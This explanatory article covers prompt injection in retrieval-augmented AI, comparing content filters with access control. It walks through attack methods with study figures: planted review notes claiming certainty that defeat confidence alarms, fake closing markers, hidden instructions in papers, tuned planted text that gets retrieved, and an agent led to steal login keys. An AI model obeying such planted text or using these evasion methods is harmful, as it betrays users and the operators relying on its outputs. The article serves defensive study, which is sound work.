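# Content-based filtering and access control as defences against prompt injection in retrieval-augmented AI

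## Retrieval pipelines, prompt injection and the two kinds of safeguard

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents from a store and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. Companies use RAG to supply information that the model's training data does not include, such as last week's support tickets or an internal pricing memo. Anyone who wrote a fetched document can therefore influence what the model does. Prompt injection is the deliberate use of text in the model's input to change its behaviour.

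Developers defend against prompt injection in two ways. A content-based filter keeps, ranks, labels or blocks text based on what it says. Access control applies rules about who may read, write or do what, regardless of the text's wording. An attacker who can choose a document's wording usually cannot choose the facts that access control depends on.

Suppose a retailer gives its staff an assistant that can send email and search public product reviews, customer support tickets and restricted staff memos on matters such as supplier prices and planned recalls. Dana, who works in support, asks it why customers keep returning a certain kettle.

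### One request through the pipeline

Much of the work happens before Dana types anything. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the standard procedure into an offline indexing phase and an online generation phase. During indexing, software cuts each document into chunks, short passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested chunks of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with no overlap between neighbours. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at sentences or sections and letting chunks overlap a little, so that context is not lost at the cuts. A typical review fits in one chunk, while a long memo might fill thirty.

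An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (384 in the *Systems-Level Analysis* set-up). Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The vectors go into an index. Many systems also keep a keyword index, which matches exact strings such as order numbers.

*Agentic Large Language Models* also advises keeping headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata beside the text. This is important for security. If the retailer's own code fills in the author field from the customer's login, a reviewer cannot change that field through the text of a review.

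When Dana's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it to a vector $q$, and the retriever compares $q$ with the vector $c$ of each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The score reaches 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The retriever always returns the $k$ highest-scoring chunks, even when fewer than $k$ are useful. In a worked example from Kim and colleagues, a question about revenue growth from 2023 to 2024 retrieves the two revenue figures and a sentence about the company's headquarters in Zurich.

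A reranker may then reorder the candidate passages, often with a slower model that examines the question and each passage together, and the system keeps the top few. (The reranker in *Systems-Level Analysis* made little difference, perhaps because it relied on nearly the same signal as the first search.) Software pastes the selected passages into a template with the developer's instructions and Dana's question, producing one long string that becomes a single sequence of tokens.

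The pipeline in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) prepends each chunk's metadata to the chunk before it enters the prompt. This may help the model. However, while code can check an author field in the index, the same field in the prompt is just more text, and a reviewer can type text that looks the same.

The model uses the sequence to generate either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that specifies a function and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message body. Ordinary code then executes the call.

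### Direct and indirect injection

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" after public demonstrations in which a user's text overrode a developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text in material the system is likely to fetch.

The user is the attacker in a direct injection but may be a victim in an indirect one, as when Dana asks an honest question and the instruction comes from a stranger's review. An injection is called a hijack when it changes the model's decision to the one the attacker wanted.

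Planted text does not have to look hostile. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed questions and asking for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from it. Both assistants solved it. The mathematics was correct and nobody was harmed, but the hidden problem had changed the assignment in a way that someone reading the page could not see.

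Criminals have started to use the same gap. Mascellino's (2026) *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, as it had in the two earlier versions. Recorded incidents remain fairly few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement of the danger more than a count of attacks.

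### One sequence, no enforced boundary

Willison saw a parallel with SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that use databases. Programs send commands to these databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by inserting a visitor's text directly into it, the visitor can type SQL into a form and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder in it and passing the visitor's text separately. The database engine then never interprets that text as a command, whatever characters it contains.

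Willison wanted the same arrangement for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model of the time already had two such slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison had come to think that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on current architectures.

The model processes both slots in the same calculation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there is only ever the "next token". The model predicts a continuation from everything before it, and no step in that prediction ensures that only the developer's tokens are treated as instructions.

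Developers use role tags to label text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these tags affect a model's internal representation of roles. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations, using identical text wrapped in different tags so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the probes on a conversation in which the style of the text didn't match its tags. In one open model, the probes gave an average probability of 85% to the role that matched the text's style and 2% to the role named by its tags.

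Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. This is a correlation, but in a separate test Ye and colleagues reworded injected passages to remove the telltale style while keeping the meaning, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Models seem to rely heavily on style where they should rely on the tags.

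Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, approach the question from theory. Suppose a classifier must guess, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

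$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}},\,P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best possible classifier still misclassifies one case in a hundred. The overlap is easy to show for single tokens, since the word "refund" gets the same vector in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's review.

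But models act on representations that later layers compute from the whole context, not on single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for these representations and do not prove it, although the probe measurements make the assumption plausible. Their theorem rules out only perfect prevention, so it gives no estimate of how often a well-trained model will fail. It also does not apply to a separate program outside the model that decides whether an email may be sent.

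Delimiters and written warnings are still worth using. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary, and David C recommends marking external text because it makes a successful injection harder.

### What each safeguard takes as its input

A content-based filter computes its decision $d$ from the text $x$:

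$$d=f(x)$$

The function $f$ might be a list of banned phrases, a trained classifier or a language model that follows a written criterion. The relevance search in a RAG pipeline also has this form, so the retailer's system contains a content-based filter even if nobody installed one for security. In every case the attacker may have written $x$, so a review can affect how a filter judges it, for example by getting a model to label a complaint as praise.

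Access control computes its decision from other things:

$$d=g(\text{subject},\ \text{object},\ \text{operation},\ \text{policy})$$

These terms come from the *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for US federal agencies. A subject asks to perform an operation on an object. The access control mechanism collects the attributes of both, sometimes adds circumstances such as the time or place, checks them against a policy, and enforces the decision. In the guide's example, a rule lets nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who moves to another department loses this access without any change to the rule.

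The document's wording is not an input to $g$. For the retailer, the inputs are Dana's login, the recorded owner of each memo and the company's rules, and an injected sentence cannot change any of them. *From Models to Services* (2026) therefore says that defences outside the model provide guarantees that hold whether or not the model resists injection.

Those guarantees depend on correct inputs. Authentication establishes who Dana is before access control applies, and NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* defines it as proof "to some reasonable degree". Someone with Dana's password gets Dana's permissions. Attributes can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues allow automated scanning tools to assign them to documents, and if a tool reads a memo and marks it harmless, the later permission check depends on the memo's wording after all.

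Access control also doesn't assess the quality of content. If one ordinary customer account posts a review about a leaking lid and another posts a review with a planted instruction, a permission check treats the reviews alike because both accounts had permission to post. Only a step that examines the text can tell them apart. Strict separation reduces flexibility too. *From Models to Services* notes that architectures which stop untrusted data from steering a program cannot express tasks whose next step must depend on that data.

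### Reading, writing and acting

"Access" covers several different powers. NIST's *access type* entry in its security glossary lists read, write, execute and delete among the separate privileges that a person or program may hold. For a RAG system it helps to keep reading, writing and acting apart. The retailer's policy might look like this:

| Material | Who may write it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
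| Product reviews | Any customer with an account | Everyone |
| Support tickets | The customer concerned and support staff | The customer concerned and support staff |
| Staff memos | Named managers | Staff whom the memo's owner has listed |

Limits on reading protect confidentiality by restricting who may learn something, while limits on writing protect integrity by restricting who may influence it. A source can need much more of one protection than the other. The reviews, for example, hold no secrets, but they are the easiest place in the system for a stranger to leave text.

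A third question is which actions are permitted, such as sending email. Suppose Dana is allowed to read a recall memo and to send email through the assistant. The assistant fetches the memo together with a review that contains an injected instruction, and then emails the memo to the reviewer. Separate checks on each permission would all pass, because the reviewer was allowed to post, Dana was allowed to read both documents, and the assistant was allowed to send email. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority has tricked it into using that authority on their behalf.

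Greshake and colleagues described this combination in 2023, when they warned of attacks on personal assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send messages. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 OWASP list puts "excessive agency" third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. If the assistant couldn't send email, the same review could still spoil Dana's answer, but it could no longer make the assistant email the memo to a stranger.

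### Measuring failure

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal, so it depends on what that goal is. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a private file to a remote server. By that measure, ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Counting every reply that the injected text visibly affected could produce a higher rate from the same runs.

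Two further rates describe a detector's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 100,000 reviews contain injections, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 injections and misses 5. It also flags 999 harmless reviews, so about nine in ten flags are false alarms, and many of those may be complaints that Dana needed to see.

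An injection that a filter misses succeeds only if the retriever selects it and the model follows it. But the rates hold only for the attacks tested. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can succeed far more often. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Rewording a document doesn't help an attacker get past a permission check that never examines the text, so testers of such a check look for mistakes in the policy, the identity records and the code.

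## Selecting text by label or sentiment

To answer Dana's question about the kettle, the retailer's assistant might first narrow a few thousand reviews down to the complaints. A common method is to give a language model one review at a time, with a question ("Is this review positive or negative?") and a fixed list of allowed answers. The model returns a probability for each answer, and ordinary code acts on the highest. For example, the code keeps a review that gets 0.91 for negative and 0.09 for positive, but removes any review labelled positive before the assistant can read it.

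A language model computes such probabilities anyway, because it assigns one to every possible next token. A program can ask for an option letter and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". Some companies also sell models that return only a label and its probabilities. In symbols, the code picks

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{i}\;p(y_i\mid x,e)$$

where $x$ is the review, $e$ is the developer's question and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the allowed labels. The developer controls the question and the labels, but a customer wrote $x$.

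### Semantic filters in SQL

Database companies have built this kind of selection into SQL. A semantic filter is a database condition, stated in ordinary language, that a language model judges row by row. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) defines it as

$$\sigma_{M(e)}(T)=\{\,t\in T \mid M(t,e)=\text{True}\,\}$$

Here $T$ is a table, $t$ is one of its rows, $e$ is the condition and $M$ is the model. The filter returns every row for which the model outputs "True".

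Chung, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *100x Cost & Latency Reduction*, give an example from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. This query keeps only the positive reviews in a table:

```sql
SELECT review
FROM amazon_polarity.reviews
WHERE AI.IF("The review is positive: ", review);
```

An ordinary condition such as `WHERE product_id = 512` compares two values. `AI.IF` sends a sentence and the review's text to a model and keeps the row if the model classifies the sentence as true. The two conditions look similar in a query, but `AI.IF` lets any reviewer put instructions to the model in a review.

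Snowflake, another data warehouse company, offers a similar function called `AI_FILTER`, which returns true or false inside a `WHERE` clause. `AI_CLASSIFY` assigns each row to one category from a list. *Cortex AISQL* (Liskowski, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a product manager who uses one query to find support conversations with frustrated customers, match them to products, grade each problem's severity and summarise the results. Snowflake's customers already run such queries in production. The model labels each row in a separate call, so an injection in one row can change only that row's label, but the wrong label carries into every later count and summary.

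A filter on a million rows could need a million model calls, so both companies try to use cheaper models for most of the work. In the BigQuery prototype, a language model labels a small sample of rows, and the system then trains a simple statistical classifier on their embeddings to reproduce those labels. On a table of 10 million rows, this made the query 329 times faster and 728 times cheaper. The classifier can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't control it by planting them in the text. But its output still depends on the wording, and a hijacked model may have supplied the labels it was trained on.

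Snowflake's engine sends most rows to a small model and passes only the uncertain ones to a stronger model. Liskowski and colleagues report speedups of two to six times, with 90–95% of the stronger model's quality. Those figures are for ordinary data. The design is vulnerable to attack because an injection that makes the small model confident also keeps the row from reaching the stronger one.

### Why a list of allowed labels is not enough

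A fixed list of labels limits what an injection can do. A classifier that can answer only "positive" or "negative" can't email a recall memo to a stranger. But someone who wants to hide a complaint needs only the answer "positive". Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* that a check that rejects answers outside the list can't catch this, because the hijacked answer is an allowed label.

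The probabilities are the only other output the program receives. A hijacked model might be less confident, since the article points to one label and the injected text to another. Yao and colleagues tested whether a low-confidence alarm could detect the hijacking.

They used three general language models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash) and two decision models (Microsoft-Decision-1 and TypeSafe's Jev 1.14), which their providers offer only for typed answers such as a choice among options. In one task, the systems sorted news articles into four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). In the other, they decided whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

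In the main attack, the attacker added a short note at the end of the article that presented a randomly chosen wrong topic as a label somebody had already verified. An attacker can write such a note without knowing that an alarm exists.

### Setting the alarm

Let $p_{\max}$ be the probability of the winning label. The alarm sends an article to a person for review when

$$1-p_{\max}>\tau$$

Defenders rarely have a collection of labelled hijacks, so Yao and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ using only clean articles, meaning articles with no injected text. They aimed for an alarm on at most 5% of clean inputs. For $n$ clean articles, they sorted the scores $1-p_{\max}$ from smallest to largest and took the score at position

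$$\lceil (n+1)(1-0.05)\rceil$$

With 100 articles, this is the 96th score. If a new clean article comes from the same source and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to land in any of 101 positions relative to the 100 old ones. Only the top five positions set off the alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, or just under 5%.

On GPT-6 Luna, the rule gave a threshold of 0.38, so the alarm went off whenever the top probability fell below 0.62. It went off for 3.5% of 200 other clean articles.

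Yao and colleagues then attacked the same 200 articles. For 11 of them, the model's clean answer already matched the attacker's label, so there was nothing to hijack. Of the 189 eligible articles, the note hijacked 114. The alarm caught 38 of those hijacks and missed 76. This gives two different failure rates:

$$\frac{76}{114}\approx 67\%\qquad\qquad\frac{76}{189}\approx 40\%$$

The alarm missed 67% of the hijacks, and 40% of all eligible articles ended up with the attacker's label and no alarm. The second figure also depends on how many articles were hijacked, so the two can differ greatly. On Jev 1.14, the alarm missed 12 of 13 hijacks, but those 12 were only 6% of the eligible articles.

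Across the three general models, the alarm missed 54–73% of hijacks in this run. A larger run, with 500 articles for setting the threshold and 400 for testing, gave 36–54%. The larger run is more reliable because the threshold depends on the few clean articles the model is least sure about. For GPT-6 Luna, the alarm missed 67% of hijacks in the first run, with a 95% range of 34% to 95%. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 calibration articles from the larger set of 500, the missed share on that model mostly fell between 24% and 64%, so a company that sets its alarm with 100 examples has little idea how many attacks it will catch.

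### How a good ranking score hides a poor alarm

Low confidence looked like an excellent signal of a hijack by a common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hijack gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate test with fifteen different injected texts, Yao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.92–0.93 on all five systems.

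An invented example shows how a high AUROC is compatible with so many misses. Suppose a model's top probability is above 0.9 for 92 of 100 clean articles, below 0.7 for the other eight, and 0.73 for every hijacked answer. Each hijack then has a lower top probability than 92 of the 100 clean articles, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a cutoff high enough to catch the hijacks would also flag the other eight clean articles, which is more than the 5% allowance. The defender has to lower the cutoff until it flags only the five clean articles with the lowest top probabilities, and it then misses every hijack.

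Real hijacks vary in confidence, so a real alarm catches some of them. The misses still have the same cause. AUROC compares hijacked answers with all the clean ones, while the alarm's cutoff depends on the few clean answers that were already doubtful. Allowing more false alarms catches more hijacks. With a 10% false-alarm target, the alarm missed 22–35% of the hijacks in the larger run, but people had to review about twice as many clean articles.

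### When the injected text also claims certainty

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker does not try to evade the alarm. Yao and colleagues next added a sentence to the note that claimed the label was certain and asked the model to give it full probability. An attacker can write this sentence without access to the model or knowledge of the threshold, and only has to guess that the defender checks confidence.

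With the longer note, the share of eligible articles hijacked rose from 23–60% to 99–100% across the three general models. On GPT-6 Luna, the note hijacked 187 of the 189 eligible articles, and the alarm missed 186 of those hijacks. Across the three models, the alarm missed 99–100% of hijacks in the main run and 95–100% in the larger run.

The added sentence hijacked articles that the plain note had failed to hijack, and it made the wrong answers more confident. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked only at articles that both notes had hijacked. For GPT-6 Luna there were 114 of these, and the alarm missed 32 percentage points more of them when the note included the claim of certainty. The top probability of the typical hijacked answer on that model rose from 0.68 to 0.96.

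This worked because the model computes the label and its confidence score from the same text, so whoever writes that text can influence both. Other scores derived from the probabilities have the same weakness. The researchers tried alarms based on the gap between the top two labels and on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, but these still missed 93–100% of the hijacks.

Film reviews gave similar results, with 98–100% of hijacks missed. On GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash, even the ranking signal disappeared, with AUROC falling to 0.51. On news articles, a more capable attacker, who could query the model and test combinations of phrases, got 98–100% of eligible articles past the alarm on the three general models. The single handwritten sentence had already left little room for improvement.

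Yao and colleagues also cite work by Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram on guardrail models, which decide whether to allow a request. Sending the 10% of decisions with the narrowest margins to human review reduced the attack success rate only from 60% to 54%.

### Second opinions, warnings and rules

Agreement between two answers is weak evidence that a label is correct when both come from text with the same injected sentence. Yao and colleagues gave the attacked article to a second general model and compared the two answers. In every pairing of the three models, the second chose the attacker's label for 99–100% of the articles on which the certainty note had hijacked the first. When they asked the first model again, with the question reworded and the options reordered, it repeated the attacker's label every time.

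Checking against a second system worked better when the note seldom misled that system. Jev 1.14 gave the attacker's answer on only 10–12% of these hijacks. With Jev as the second system, only 22 of 192 hijacks on Kimi-K3 and 23 of 193 on Qwen3.8-Flash got past the combined check. The pairing failed on GPT-6 Luna because the two systems disagreed on 6% of clean calibration articles, which alone exceeded the 5% allowance for false alarms.

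The researchers also tried changing the prompt. One version added a brief warning after the question that the article was untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions in it. Another placed the article between opening and closing markers and explicitly told the model to treat everything between them as material to classify and not to trust any claim there about the correct topic. The table shows the share of eligible articles that the certainty note hijacked under each prompt.

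| System | No instruction | Brief warning | Markers and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% |

On the general models, the warning reduced hijacks caused by the plain note by 13–22 percentage points but had almost no effect on those caused by the claim of certainty. The markers and rules worked much better, and accuracy on clean articles changed by no more than one point.

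The placement of the rules explained GPT-6 Luna's 33% hijack rate. It had received them after the question, while Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash had received them in the system message, the part of a request that holds the developer's instructions. When the researchers moved the rules, unchanged, into GPT-6 Luna's system message, the rate fell to 3%. Adding a description of the model's role and task lowered it to 1%.

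Placement mattered even more against an attacker who knew about the markers. Text that imitated the closing marker hijacked 89% of eligible articles on GPT-6 Luna when the rules came after the question, but only 3–4% when the rules were in the system message.

This result is more favourable to role tags than the probe measurements by Ye and colleagues, since the tags evidently have some effect. However, the comparison of placements covers only one model and three handwritten attack texts. A defender can reasonably adopt the system message today because it takes almost no effort, but a determined attacker might exceed the reported 1–3%.

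### Decision models and the limits of the study

The decision models resisted the notes better than the general models did. The plain note hijacked 1 of 188 eligible news articles on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 13 of 190 on Jev 1.14. The brief warning failed on the general models, but in these tests it reduced the number of articles the certainty note hijacked on Microsoft-Decision-1 from 288 of 384 to none.

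However, without the warning, the certainty note hijacked about three-quarters of news articles on Microsoft-Decision-1, and the alarm missed most of those hijacks. On film reviews, the plain note hijacked 43% of eligible sentences on Jev 1.14. When the attacker could query the models and adjust the text, hijack rates on news rose to 95% for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 78% for Jev 1.14.

The experiment also can't isolate the cause of the resistance, because the five systems differ in their models, their prompts and the way they report probabilities. Specialised training may matter more than a different design, since Microsoft made its decision model by further training an open language model, Qwen3.5-9B.

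The study has other limits that matter for anyone applying its results. Yao and colleagues used only English texts and tasks with two or four labels. They tested only one version each of the second opinions, the warning and the rules, and only on news. They ran Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash with reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons before it answers might do better or worse. They did not test detectors that inspect the input for injected instructions. These limits don't change the finding that the confidence alarm failed against a single sentence that any attacker could think of, but they leave it unclear how well the markers and rules would protect a retailer's reviews.

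### Manipulated reviews of scientific papers

People have tried this outside the laboratory, in academic peer review. Reviewers for many computer science conferences give each paper a numerical rating, and some of them now let a language model write the review, often against the rules. The rating is a label from a fixed list. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024, the list had six values, from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept).

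Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, imitated a careless reviewer who has a model do the whole review. Ten models each reviewed 1,000 ICLR 2024 submissions three times: once with no injected text, once with a short text asking for high scores, and once with one asking for low scores. For some of these models, the table gives the share of papers that received one of the three accepting ratings.

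| Model | No injection | Asking for high scores | Asking for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The human reviewers of the same papers gave accepting ratings 43% of the time. Several models approved nearly everything without any injection, even though their prompt gave the conference's acceptance rate as below 25%. The request for high scores could therefore barely raise their approval rates, and the clearest evidence that injections controlled their ratings is the drop from 94% or 99% to zero.

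Llama 3.1 looks robust, but it gave ratings not on the list in 56% of its reviews. Two other models that hardly reacted to the injections had the same problem. All five models that always gave valid ratings swung to 99–100% in one direction and to 0% in the other. Keuper speculates that a model's skill at following instructions makes it easier to manipulate. If so, the models most useful as classifiers would also be the most vulnerable to injection, at least without training against it.

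Such training seems to have helped since. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 898 papers from three conferences. They inserted text that looked harmless on the page but that software extracted as a command. Of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had first rated below 8 out of 10, the command raised 63–69% to at least 8, depending on the conference. The equivalent figure was at most 5% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

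Li and colleagues also found that the written criticism became milder in 38–41% of Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews. That number is hard to interpret because it leaves out the reviews that became harsher, and some change between two runs is normal.

Newer models can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. The hidden instruction in this study was a blunt command of a kind that had been public for years, and resistance to one familiar wording is weak evidence of resistance to another. GPT-6 Luna is newer than GPT-5.4, but a note that merely stated a false label as fact hijacked it on 60% of eligible news articles. The models and tasks differ, so this is not a direct comparison.

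### Hidden instructions in real manuscripts

Authors were hiding instructions in their papers by the summer of 2025. Reporters from Nikkei Asia found 17 such papers on arXiv, a public server for papers not yet peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18. The instructions were in white text or tiny type, which people overlook but text-extraction software reads normally.

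Lin sorted the instructions into four types. Ten papers contained only a request for a favourable review, three contained only a request for a recommendation to accept, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline of the review for the model, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

The true number is probably higher, because Lin searched only for known phrases, and authors can hide an instruction in the copy they submit to a conference and remove it before they publish. The count also doesn't show that any of these papers got a better decision. In a small test by Lin, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for critical comments.

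Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because all of these instructions helped the author, whereas a genuine trap would reveal the use of AI without helping the author.

Conference organisers have since set neutral traps of this kind themselves. In its *Peer-review Ethics*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbids any attempt at prompt injection. Yet its organisers used injected text to catch hundreds of reviewers who had misused language models, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules. When the organisers of NeurIPS,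 another large conference, also used hidden prompts, some researchers objected to being treated as suspects.

These traps are better evidence that injected text works in practice than the count of manuscripts is, because a trap catches a reviewer only when a model acts on the planted instruction. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers noticed the text and removed it, or used a model that ignored it.

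An author may be able to influence a model's assessment without injecting an instruction. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) surveys experiments in which changes of presentation raised a model's assessment of a paper while the scientific evidence stayed the same. Authors can also ask a model for feedback repeatedly and revise the paper until the score improves. Wang and colleagues caution that a higher score for the same content doesn't prove manipulation, since the new version may simply be clearer. A retailer that uses a model to label reviews faces the same ambiguity. If a seller learns which phrases lead the model to label a lukewarm review positive, the seller can put them into ordinary sentences, and a detector that looks for injected instructions will find none.

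## Retrieving and ranking text by relevance

Suppose the retailer drops its sentiment filter and lets the assistant use any review. The assistant still can't take in thousands of them, so the search selects a handful for the model, and this selection also depends on what the reviews say. If an honest complaint ranks fiftieth for Dana's question, her answer will omit it, just as if a classifier had labelled it praise. A planted review that ranks first will enter the prompt.

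### Getting into the top results

The retriever ranks chunks by their cosine similarity to the question. Let $E$ be the embedding model. A planted text $p$ gets into the top $k$ results for a question $q$ when

$$\mathrm{sim}(E(q),E(p))>s_k(q)$$

where $s_k(q)$ is the score of the $k$-th best honest chunk. An outside author controls only $p$. They can't lower the scores of honest reviews or choose Dana's question, although they may be able to guess it. But many embedding models are public or available as a paid service, so the author can often calculate the left-hand side before posting anything. The score takes no account of who wrote the text or whether it is true.

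*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could use a few planted texts to make a system give a particular false answer to a particular question. The attacker knew the question but had no access to the retriever, the collection or the language model. For each of 100 questions, the researchers added five false passages to a collection of about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

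Five planted texts in a collection of 2.7 million usually took nearly all the places in the results, because the retriever returned only five passages per question. The success rate fell when the retriever returned more than five, because genuine passages then reached the model too.

Those passages contained false claims. Planted instructions are harder to get retrieved, because an instruction to an AI system doesn't resemble a question about kettles. Many earlier tests of indirect injection avoided this problem by putting the hostile text directly into the model's input. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a USENIX Security paper, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would find such text. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 ordinary questions for each, and planted one hostile text per question. Text that hadn't been adjusted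 for search never reached the top five results in any collection.

The attacker then tuned the planted text to each question. The attacker knew the question and could send text to the embedding model and get vectors back, but couldn't see the collection or the model's internals. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question. In seven of the collections, the planted text now reached the top five results for nearly every question. In harder collections, it typically did so for more than 80% of questions.

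The attack failed more often when genuine documents closely matched the question, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the fifth-best genuine passage had a similarity to the question of about 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. By the same reasoning, a planted review about the kettle would be less likely to be retrieved if hundreds of customers had already described why they returned it than if the kettle had only three reviews.

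Larger embedding models were no safer. Text tuned for one model sometimes failed on another. For example, text tuned for a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time with OpenAI's model. But text tuned for OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested, so keeping the choice of model secret gives only partial protection. Chang and colleagues also tried three defences, including rewording the question before the search, but each failed once the attacker adapted. They did not test reranking or searches that combine embeddings with keywords.

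Finally, the researchers tested what happened after retrieval, using ten common questions about a real mailbox from the Enron email archive. They planted one malicious email, which the search found in nearly every trial of both systems tested. In a system of several cooperating agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the email led to the theft of private login keys in 80% of trials. With a single agent on the same model, the rate was only 2–4%. The researchers suggest that in the multi-agent system, the agent that ran the malicious code had received it from another agent and never saw the email. The injected instructions also differed between the two systems, so the gap may have more than one cause.

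### Ranking by comparison

Many systems pass the retrieved candidates to a reranker, and a language model can rerank them in several ways. In pointwise ranking, it scores each document separately, much as a semantic filter evaluates each row, so a planted review can raise only its own score.

The other methods compare documents within one prompt. In pairwise ranking, the model receives a question and two documents and picks the more relevant one. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates would take 4,950 calls. In setwise ranking, the model picks the most relevant document from a small set, such as four documents, and ordinary code combines these choices into a full ranking. In listwise ranking, the model receives a whole list in one prompt and reorders it.

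An outside author has more influence when several reviews share a prompt. In a pairwise or setwise call, a planted review can outrank the honest reviews beside it, and in a listwise call it can affect the position of every candidate. Someone with an honest complaint can't prevent this by writing more clearly, because the text that lowers the complaint's rank is in another person's review.

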